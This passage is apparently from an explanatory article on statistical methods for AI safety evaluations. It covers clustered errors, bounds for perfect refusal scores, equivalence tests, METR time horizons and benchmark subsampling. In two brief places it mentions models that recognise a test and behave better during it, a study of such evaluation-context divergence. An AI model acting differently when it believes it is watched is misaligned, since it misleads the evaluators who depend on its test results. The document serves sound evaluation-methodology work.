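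In the two-model example, suppose B receives each of the 100 requests 25 times, always gives the same reply, and the method finds the 20 scenarios. The interval for B's refusal rate would run from about 89.0% to 89.7%, whereas the clustered standard error for new scenarios is 6.7 points. The interval would exclude the 90% that B scored, because the uniform prior moves each scenario's estimated rate slightly towards 50%.

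The calculation method may also contribute to the narrowness. If the largest overcount, 5.6, came from the 36 Repeat prompts, those prompts would form six or seven clusters. The prior produces seven or fewer clusters in only about ten of 10,000 draws, and an equally large overcount would be even rarer for the larger sets. An interval based on so few useful draws can easily be too narrow.

Weighting clusters equally changes the estimate itself. Suppose a set has eight rewordings of an attack that always works and two unrelated attacks that never do. The success rate is 80% averaged over prompts and 33% averaged over the three kinds of attack. In the ANSI results, Mamba is 10 points above Pythia on the plain average, 2 points above with inferred clusters, and 3 points below with human labels. Equal weights make sense if the developers wrote extra versions of an attack for convenience. If they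 wrote more versions because real attackers use that approach more often, the plain average may be closer to the risk in practice. Ailem and colleagues argue that no single weighting is right for every use.

### When there are few clusters

Even with correct labels, the clustered standard error is unreliable when a suite has few clusters. The variation between clusters has to be estimated from a handful of totals, so the estimate is noisy, and it tends to be too low. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2008), Cameron, Gelbach and Miller warned that standard tests can find too many false differences with 5 to 30 clusters, a range that includes the two-model example, which has 20.

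The simplest remedy is to use a *t*-distribution. With *G* clusters, the analyst multiplies the clustered variance by *G*/(*G* − 1) and replaces 1.96 with the value for *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 clusters. The standard error of the 6-point gap between A and B rises from 5.8 to 6.0 points. When clusters differ in size, a few large ones can dominate the result, so statisticians use fewer degrees of freedom and a corrected standard error called CR2.

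Having few items can matter for borderline results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied whether further training changes how models react to prompts that look like a test. It had 840 results but only 20 items. Its p-values, clustered by item, were 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harmful replies. A t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of items, would give about 0.06 and 0.04. The paper calls the refusal result fragile because there are few clusters, and describes a planned study with 480 items.

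Cameron and colleagues recommended the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which for a gap between two models works as follows:

1. Add up the differences between the models within each scenario, and divide the overall gap by its clustered standard error.
2. Flip a coin for each scenario, and on tails reverse the sign of all its differences.
3. Recalculate the gap and its standard error, and divide one by the other again.
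4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as the original one.

In their simulations, this reduced false positive rates from 10% to the intended 5%. For a simple average over equal clusters, it is equivalent to a *sign-flip test*, which compares the totals directly without using a standard error.

In the example, only three scenarios show a difference, with totals of +4, +4 and −2. Flipping their signs gives eight equally likely combinations, with sums of 10, 6, 2, 2, −2, −2, −6 and −10. Four of these are at least as far from zero as the observed 6, so the p-value is 0.5. If A had done better on all three scenarios, the p-value would be 0.25, the lowest possible with three scenarios and the same limit as for the exact test on scenario counts. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six scenarios that differ, and if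 exactly six differ, all must favour the same model.

| Method | p-value | 95% interval for the 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, normal distribution | 0.30 | −5.5 to 17.5 points |
| Clustered standard error, *t*-distribution | 0.33 | −6.6 to 18.6 points |
| Sign-flip test on scenario totals | 0.50 | −5.0 to 17.8 points |

The last interval contains every gap that the sign-flip test would not reject after subtracting it from each scenario's difference between the models. The test is exact for any number of scenarios if each difference is equally likely to favour either model. This condition is stricter than the models having the same average refusal rate. If one model is slightly better on most scenarios and much worse on a few, the averages can be equal while the test's false positive rate exceeds 5%.

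The *t*-distribution, the wild cluster bootstrap and the sign-flip test are well-established frequentist methods for comparing two models on clustered data. Bowyer and colleagues found no such methods readily available, but they were considering a single model's score, for which their claim is more defensible. The sign-flip test, for instance, makes little sense for a refusal rate near 90%, which has no natural symmetry.

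One option for a single score is to put the effective number of items into the Wilson formula. Model B's score of 90% then has an interval from 70% to 97% with 20 effective items, compared with 83% to 94% for 100 unrelated requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic. Bowyer and colleagues didn't include it in their clustered simulation, so we can't tell from their results whether the Bayesian model would do better than this method.

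The heuristic also needs an estimate of *r*, and a safe model has too few failures to provide a reliable one. Model A has four failures, which put its *r* at 0.09 and its interval at 89% to 99%. If its true *r* were 1, like B's, the interval would start at 78%. Evaluators could instead use an *r* estimated from models they tested earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are software repositories, Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much clustering would increase the standard deviation for 119 others. The median prediction was within 3% for samples from two or more repositories, and three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as ten. Individual models can still differ from the median, as A and B do.

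## Scores near the ceiling and suites with no failures

Model A's four failures in the two-model example give only a rough estimate of how similar its results are within a scenario. A model that passes every item gives no estimate, and the standard formulas then give an uncertainty of zero. Safety suites often produce such results because developers train their models to pass tests like these.

### Why the error bar vanishes

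The Wald interval uses the spread of the observed results to estimate how much the score would vary. When a model passes every item, *p*(1 − *p*) is 1 × 0, so the standard error is zero whether the suite has ten items or ten thousand. The same happens at 0%. Miller's clustered formula also gives zero, because it sums products of the items' deviations from the average, and every deviation is zero. The bootstrap does too, since every resample has the same score.

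Bowyer and colleagues also calculate that, for a score below 100% on *n* independent items, the 95% Wald interval extends past 100% when the share of failures is below 1/(1 + *n*/1.96²). With 14 or more items, this happens whenever the model has one, two or three failures.

### The rule of three

An evaluator can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. Let *p* now be the true failure rate. A model passes *n* unrelated items with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

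(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in 100 unrelated items, the failure rate could be as high as 3.0%. The usual two-sided intervals put 2.5% instead of 5% in the upper tail and have slightly higher upper limits, 3.6% for Clopper-Pearson and 3.7% for Wilson.

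If the 100 items amount to only 20 independent ones, as when all five wordings of each scenario share a result, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. When results within a scenario are only partly correlated, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, advises against putting the effective number of items into the same formula, because an exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate.

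| Intraclass correlation | Effective number of items | Upper bound from the effective number | Upper bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 71 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two methods agree in the last row because 20 scenarios that each pass or fail as a whole are 20 independent trials. In the intermediate rows, the shortcut gives a higher bound than the beta-binomial model, so it is more cautious.

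Both methods need a value for the intraclass correlation, which evaluators can't estimate from a suite without failures because it is a covariance divided by a variance, and both are zero. One hundred passes look the same whether the wordings of a scenario are unrelated or always share a result. The evaluator has to assume a value or take it from models that failed more often. The bound is 3.5% with model A's correlation of 0.09 and 13.9% with model B's correlation of 1. Without good evidence for a lower value, evaluators should also publish the bound for a correlation of 1, which they can calculate from the number of scenarios alone.

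### Perfect scores in system cards

For harmful child-safety requests without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 99.90% (± 0.15) for Claude Fable 5.1, a range that extends above 100%. The same table lists Fable 5 and Opus 5 at 100% with no error bar. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic says the model has "saturated" these tests. The tables don't give the number of prompts, so readers can't apply the rule of three.

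Judging by these scores, the undefined ± is probably the half-width of a 95% interval. Fable 5.1's failure rate is 0.10%, but the figure after ± is 0.15. A plain standard error can't exceed the failure rate when there is at least one failure, and neither can a clustered one if the clusters are about the same size. The half-width of a 95% interval can be almost twice the failure rate.

In multi-turn child-safety conversations on claude.ai, Opus 5 scored 99% (± 2) and Fable 5.1 scored 100%, again with no error bar. On the same reading, one failure in about 100 unrelated conversations would give Opus 5's numbers. If Fable 5.1 had a similar number of conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, and the two scores would differ by only one failed conversation.

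### Six disagreements

When one model has a perfect score, every discordant item is a failure by the other. With *k* discordant items, the exact McNemar test then gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵏ.

| Disagreements, all favouring one model | Exact McNemar | Mid-p McNemar | Paired normal approximation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
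| 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Under the exact test, a score of 100 out of 100 differs significantly from 94 but not from 95. Under the normal approximation, it differs significantly even from 96. Significance under the exact test requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. If one disagreement goes the other way, it requires at least nine in total, split eight to one.

The size of the suite matters only because it affects how many items the models disagree on. Six failures lower a score by 6 percentage points on a suite of 100 items and by 0.6 points on a suite of 1,000. If the failures come from rewordings of one scenario, even the sixth adds little evidence, because the comparison needs six different scenarios. Two models that both score 100% disagree on no items, so their results give no reason to rank one above the other.

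### Half a point or half the failures

Suppose one model passes 99.0% of tests on harmful requests and another passes 99.5%. The scores differ by half a percentage point, but the second model fails half as often (0.5% versus 1.0%). An increase from 50.0% to 50.5% would reduce failures by only 1%.

The *odds ratio* compares the two models' odds of failure, *p*/(1 − *p*), and is 0.497 in the first case. Near the ceiling it almost equals the ratio of failure rates, because 1 − *p* is close to 1 for both models. The two ratios differ more at higher failure rates. For example, if one model fails 25% of requests and another fails 50%, the ratio of failure rates is 1/2 and the odds ratio is 1/3.

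Which of two gaps is larger can depend on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of requests in Anthropic's main test and Opus 5 to 3.66%. With the claude.ai system prompt, the rates were 0.47% and 1.46%. The gap without the prompt is larger in percentage points (1.67 compared with 0.99), but the gap with the prompt is larger as a ratio. Opus 5 failed 3.1 times as often as Fable 5.1 with the prompt, whereas Fable 5.1 failed only 1.5 times as often as Opus 5 without it.

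The difference in failure rates is the better guide to total harm, because multiplying it by the number of harmful requests that users send gives the number of extra harmful replies. The ratio better describes what share of the remaining failures a change in training has removed. However, a ratio based on few failures is easy to overinterpret. For two models tested separately, the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of failures. If the models above had 10 and 5 failures in 1,000 unrelated requests, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.17 to 1.46, so the second model might fail about one sixth as often as the first, or almost one and a half times as often.

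The formula doesn't work for a perfect score because 1/*a* is infinite. A common fix is to add half a failure to each count. For scores of 100 and 95 out of 100, the interval for the ratio then runs from 0.005 to 1.6, so it rules out very little.

Ratios are also more sensitive than differences to an inaccurate judge. If two models have true failure rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, and the judge catches all the failures but also flags 1% of safe replies from both models, the measured rates will be about 1.5% and 2.0%. The difference is still half a point, but the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

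### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test can't show that a new model is as safe as the old one. Its starting assumption is that the models are equally safe, and with too little data the test will fail to reject that assumption even if it is false. If two models each fail one request out of 100, and not the same one, the McNemar p-value is 1. It is also 1 if each fails ten requests out of 1,000 with no overlap, although the larger suite gives much better evidence that the models are similar.

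An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the true gap between the models is at least as large as a margin the developer chose before the test, such as one percentage point. The models count as equivalent only if the data reject both a gap of that size in favour of the old model and one in favour of the new model, usually at the 5% level each. In practice, the developer checks whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin, using 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side. In the example, the Bonett-Price version of this interval is ±3.2 points with 100 requests and ±0.8 with 1,000, so only the larger suite supports equivalence within one point.

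A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of the two comparisons. It checks whether the data rule out the new model being worse by more than the margin, however much better it might be. This is usually what matters for a release. OpenAI's statement that Astra's decline on hateful images was not statistically significant doesn't show whether the data rule out a decline larger than the margin.

Overlapping error bars do not show that two models perform equally well. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's multi-turn child-safety results without a system prompt are "within the margin of error" of those for recent models. Fable 5.1 scored 84% (± 6) and Mythos 5 89% (± 5). If the ± figures are half-widths of 95% intervals and the scores are independent, the interval for Mythos 5's lead runs from −3 to 13 points. Fable 5.1 would pass a non-inferiority test against Mythos 5 only if the developer accepted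 a margin of about 12 points. A paired analysis could narrow the interval, but it requires the results of individual conversations.

The two-model example shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. With clustering by scenario, A's 6-point lead over B has a p-value of 0.30. The lead's 90% interval runs from −3.6 to 15.6 points, so the data are consistent with B being 15 points less safe than A.

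Two perfect scores support a limited claim of equivalence. If neither model fails any of 100 independent items, they disagree on none of them, and by the rule of three the true rate of disagreement is at most 3.0%. The gap between their failure rates can't exceed that rate, so the models are equivalent within 3.0 percentage points, or within 13.9 if the items are correlated and carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

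The result depends largely on the choice of margin. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow a failure rate to triple from 0.5% to 1.5%. Stating the margin as a ratio avoids this but requires far more data. To rule out that a new model fails more than 1.5 times as often as the old one, a developer would need about 33 failures from each, even if both models failed equally often in the test. At a failure rate of 0.5%, that takes about 6,600 unrelated items per model.

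### How many clean results prove anything

Kaur uses the mathematics behind the rule of three to calculate how far a perfect score should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is *p*, which is too high, or it is *p*/2, which is acceptable. The chance of a perfect score on *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ under the first and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ under the second. A perfect score multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio

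Λ = [ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2) ]ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*/2).

For AdvBench's 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely would lower their probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%. At a harm rate of 1%, Λ is 0.07 and that probability falls to 7%. Setting Λ to a chosen threshold and solving for *n* gives the number of prompts needed.

| What no failures would establish | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
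|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that the model is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three solved for *n*. Kaur sets the threshold for the odds that a model is unsafe by asking how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times worse and the prior odds are even, the odds must fall to a hundredth. Existing suites can meet that standard for harms that occur in 1% of replies. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for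 the rarest and most catastrophic harms.

A developer can use the item counts to interpret a perfect score, but they don't show how likely a safe model is to achieve one. A model with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of passing all 458 prompts in the first column, and a 1% chance of passing all 915. A practical test would have to allow a few failures and use more prompts.

One of the preprint's main claims, which is also easy to misread, is that a perfect score is stronger evidence than a single failure when harm is common enough. With 520 prompts, this is true for harm rates above 0.13%. But above 0.27%, as Kaur notes, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model would usually have failed more often. At a harm rate of 1%, both results are evidence of safety, and the perfect score is the stronger evidence.

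The item counts depend on several assumptions. The prompts must be independent. Kaur shows that clustering makes a perfect score more likely at any given harm rate, so clustered suites need more prompts. The harm rates are assumed, and they depend on the judge as well as the model. The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. By two measures of text similarity, prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it can also earn a perfect score that is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

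Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. If a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it would instead break the safe model 85% of the time, the reduction is only 1.5-fold. To know these rates, evaluators have to run the same campaign on a reference model known to be unsafe and, ideally, on a safe one.

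When an expert chooses each prompt in response to the previous reply, the unit to count is the campaign rather than the prompt. Anthropic reports that one outside firm sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without getting a working end-to-end exploit from that model alone. Applying the rule of three to 6,500 trials would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, which is far too low because the requests were attempts at a much smaller number of tasks.

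### METR's time horizon

The same difficulty arises when the score is not a percentage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reports an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

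METR (2026) explains the calculation in a March note. For each model, it fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Failures on long tasks limit how large *h* can be. If a model passes most of them, the data show that *h* is high but not how high, just as a perfect refusal score limits the failure rate on only one side. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours for Mythos Preview extrapolates well beyond the tests.

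METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Unlike the bootstrap of a perfect score, this one produces a wide interval, because the model fails some tasks and the number of failures varies between resamples. The interval does not include uncertainty about the choice of curve, which matters more near the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

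A few tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty and finds that most reasonable changes to the analysis keep the estimates within the published intervals.

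Opus 4.6's estimate of about 12 hours lies inside the interval for Mythos Preview. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) had predicted that METR's intervals would be too wide to separate the two models. The intervals alone don't show that the models can't be separated, because METR bootstraps each model separately. METR (2026) noted in January that error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Resampling the same tasks for both models would account for this correlation. In the same note, METR still saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

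Analysts can force an upper limit by adding assumptions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measures how long a task OpenAI's Astra can handle when it answers without written reasoning. The model had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all, reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The narrower interval depends on results nobody observed, but the change shows how little the original tasks constrained the curve.

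METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability, which would be more useful for tasks where a failure has serious consequences. According to the January note, estimating one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, the same number that the rule of three requires to show a failure rate below 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

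## Whether a small subset can stand in for the whole suite

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 unrelated items, which is expensive when each item is a long agent task, so evaluators often run only part of a suite. Hardy and colleagues note that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses reduced versions of four of its nine benchmarks, including 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

An evaluator can draw the subset at random or choose items based on earlier models' results. Sampling theory gives the error of a random subset for any new model. A chosen subset can be more accurate than a random one of the same size, but only if the new model behaves like the earlier ones.

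### Random subsets

If an evaluator draws *n* of a suite's *N* items at random, the standard error of the subset's score, as an estimate of the full suite's score, is about

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) ).

The factor (1 − *n*/*N*) is the finite-population correction, applied here to items instead of scenarios. At a score of 90%, if an evaluator draws 100 items from a suite of 400, the correction lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.6. If the suite has 10,000 items, the standard error stays close to 3.0. The error therefore depends mostly on how many items the evaluator runs, and much less on their share of the suite.

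The correction applies only if the target is the score on the full suite. If the 400 items are treated as a sample from a wider population, the full-suite score has its own standard error of 1.5 points. Combining this with the corrected error of 2.6 points gives √(2.6² + 1.5²), or 3.0 points, the same as the formula without the correction. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the suite should therefore leave the correction out. Miller does not need it because he assumes an infinite population of items. If the target is the model's average behaviour on the suite over many runs, the correction applies only to the variance between items, not to the noise in individual replies.

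An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same subset, so that the comparison stays paired. Even then, a small subset may leave out most of the evidence. In the two-model example, about one in ten random subsets of 20 requests would contain none of the ten on which A and B disagree.

### Dropping scenarios or dropping wordings

When a suite has clusters, the evaluator can draw individual items, whole clusters or one item from each cluster. The table compares these options for drawing 20 of the 100 requests in the two-model example. It gives standard errors in percentage points for two targets, the full suite and new scenarios of the same kind.

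| Requests run | B's score, full suite | B's score, new scenarios | Gap, full suite | Gap, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording from each of the 20 scenarios | 0 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 requests at random | 6.0 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| All five wordings of 4 random scenarios | 13.8 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| All 100 requests | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 5.8 |

B's result is the same for every wording of a scenario, so testing one wording from each scenario always gives B a score of 90%. The standard error for new scenarios is 6.7 points, the same as with all 100 requests, but the evaluator runs 80% fewer requests. Running every wording of just four scenarios takes the same number of requests but is far less accurate. In 63% of such draws, neither of the scenarios that B fails is included, so B scores 100%.

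The saving is smaller for model A, which fails few items and tends to pass other wordings of the same scenarios. Running one wording from each scenario raises the standard error of A's score for new scenarios from 2.3 to 4.4 points. In general, the loss of precision depends on the intraclass correlation. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.3, keeping one item per cluster makes the standard error about 50% larger.

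This approach needs scenario labels. The evaluator should also pick the wording at random, because always keeping the plainest wording would remove the ciphers, translations and persuasive appeals that some suites add in case models handle them differently.

### Anchor points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, start from the observation that many pairs of benchmark items are redundant. If earlier models that were confident of the right answer on one item were also confident on another, a new model's result on the first should predict its result on the second. The method has five steps:

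1. Record how much probability each of at least ten earlier models assigned to the right answer on every item.
2. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and calculate the correlation between every pair of items across those models.
3. Choose a few items, the *anchor points*, so that every other item correlates strongly with one of them.
4. Weight each anchor point by the share of the suite that it represents.
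5. Run the new model on the anchor points and take the weighted average of its probabilities for the right answers.

Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six language-classification tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. With 1 to 30 anchor points, it ranked the models better than random items did. In one case, they used a model's answers to 30 anchor points to predict its answers to the other 842 items of a sentiment test, and 92% of the predictions were right.

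That level of agreement would mean little on a suite where models refuse almost every request. If a model refuses 97% of requests, predicting a refusal every time gives 97% agreement but misses every failure. The original method also needs the probability of each possible answer. Companies often don't disclose these probabilities, and they have no direct equivalent when a judge grades a free-text reply. Vivek and colleagues say they do not aim to replace large benchmarks, and that anchor points can work poorly for some new models.

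### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It treats the chance of passing an item as a function of the test-taker's ability and the item's own properties. The two-parameter version is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. On a refusal suite, θ would be the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 62% of the time when *a* is 0.5 and 88% when *a* is 2. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

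In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) use a version of item response theory in which ability has several dimensions, because a model may be good at law and bad at algebra. They fit it to the results of earlier models, group items with similar parameters and keep the most central item of each group. After running a new model on this subset, they estimate its abilities and predict its chance of passing each item they did not run. The final estimate combines these predictions with the weighted score on the subset, which counts for more when the subset is large or when the predictions have been inaccurate for earlier models.

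tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. The estimated scores differed from the full scores by about 2 points on average, and by at most about 4 points for 98 of the 99 test models. The paper also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. Anchor points based directly on earlier passes and failures gave less accurate estimates for these models, while those based on item response theory were only slightly affected.

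An average error of 2 points is good for estimating a single score but large for comparing close models. If the errors for two models were independent and normally distributed, the estimated gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, about twice the 1.67-point gap between the published scores of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For two similar models, the errors might partly cancel, since the same subset could overstate or understate both scores.

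### Choosing items during the test

A fixed subset contains items that are too easy or too hard for some of the models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose each item in response to the model's earlier results, as some computerised exams do. They first fit the two-parameter formula to existing results, in their case from 102 models. Every test then starts with the same item. After each answer, they update the estimate of θ and pick the remaining item with the highest *Fisher information*,

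*a*² × P(pass) × (1 − P(pass)).

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, and doubling the item's discrimination quadruples that information. The standard error of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total information, so the test can stop once the standard error is small enough. For one model, the test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

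Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on versions of six models saved during pretraining, before any safety training. They measured how much scores fluctuated between successive versions, relative to the overall change. With 100 items per benchmark, this measure was 19.8 for random items, 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.1 for adaptive selection. The tinyBenchmarks subset was noisier than random items for tracking progress, even though it estimates final scores well. Adaptive selection also largely avoided mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. An adaptively selected test of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.75 for random items.

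The method estimates θ less precisely when a model passes nearly every item. An item gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about θ when the model has a 99% chance of passing it as when the chance is 50%. If the model passes every item, the results set no upper limit on θ, and the estimate depends on the prior. Hofmann and colleagues point out a similar problem with items that every earlier model failed, because those results don't show which of the items are harder. They recommend regularly updating the item parameters with results from newer models.

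### New models that differ from the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models for each. In one experiment, they built each method from a random group of the models and tested it on the rest. In another, they built each method from the worst half of the models and tested it on the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a stronger model. The table shows the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

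| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, adjusted by AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points with a regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Random sample with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

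For models similar to the earlier ones, a regression on a random sample beat the methods that select items carefully, so most of the gain comes from learning how earlier models' results on the subset relate to their full scores. That relation did not hold for better models. Quadrupling the number of items hardly helped the regressions, so most of their error was bias. The tinyBenchmarks method lost much less accuracy, but it no longer beat a plain average.

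AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) starts from the average of a random sample and uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on each item. The estimate is

sample average + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction for the items not run − average prediction for the items run).

If the sample happens to contain items that look easy for the new model, the second term lowers the estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses a judge model in a similar way to adjust a rate from human labels. When the predictions are useless, the adjustment averages about zero over repeated draws, so the evaluator avoids a large bias but gains no accuracy. AIPW beat the plain average for better models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only by about an eighth on average, and by almost nothing with 200 items.

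Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many items, even for similar models, but their averages support this only for better models. For similar models, the regression on 50 random items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. For better models, the best method with 50 items had an average error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for 100 random items.

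*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same reversal. For models unlike the earlier ones, plain random sampling beat every method except AIPW on all four measures, though random sampling and AIPW both did worse than the structured methods when the models were similar. The tinyBenchmarks results look more favourable partly because Maia Polo and colleagues tested on the most recent models, which are not necessarily better than all the earlier ones.

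A newly safety-trained model is likely to pass some requests and fail others that earlier models passed or failed together. Suppose an anchor point carries 10% of the weight because it represents a group of drug-related requests that earlier models handled alike. If new training teaches a model to refuse the anchor point but only half of the other requests in the group, the model's estimated refusal rate will be 5 points too high. Such errors are more likely because developers often train against the failures that earlier tests revealed.

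### Why ordinary standard errors fail for chosen items

The usual formula measures variation between random draws of items, so it doesn't apply when an evaluator picks items by a fixed rule and gets the same ones every time. The error is then the difference between the predicted score and the full score, which depends on how closely the new model follows the patterns seen in earlier models.

Selection can also exaggerate a gap. If an evaluator kept only the ten requests on which A and B disagree, A would score 80% and B 20%. The gap would grow from 6 points to 60, and from 1.9 standard errors to 2.4 under the paired formula. This increase would reflect no new evidence, because A and B had the same result on each of the 90 dropped requests.

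Weighting the items or estimating θ avoids this distortion of the average, but the standard error of θ assumes that the item parameters are known and that the items are independent given θ. The forum post *Enough is enough* points out that without this independence, precision grows more slowly than the number of items, and it proposes reducing the information accordingly. Rewordings of one scenario violate the independence assumption, and an algorithm that picks the most informative items may choose several of them and count each as independent evidence.

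An evaluator can estimate a subset's error by testing it on models that were not used to select it. The estimate holds for a new model only if that model resembles the test models. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* reports that in practice new models often do not, and tailors the subset to each new model instead.

### Reduced safety suites

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to six safety suites with results from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, used the other models to choose a subset of items, and compared the ten models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full suite. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

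The table shows the smallest tested subset size at which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90, and the results of two other methods with the same number of items. The fixed subset contains the items that most reduce uncertainty about the earlier models' abilities.

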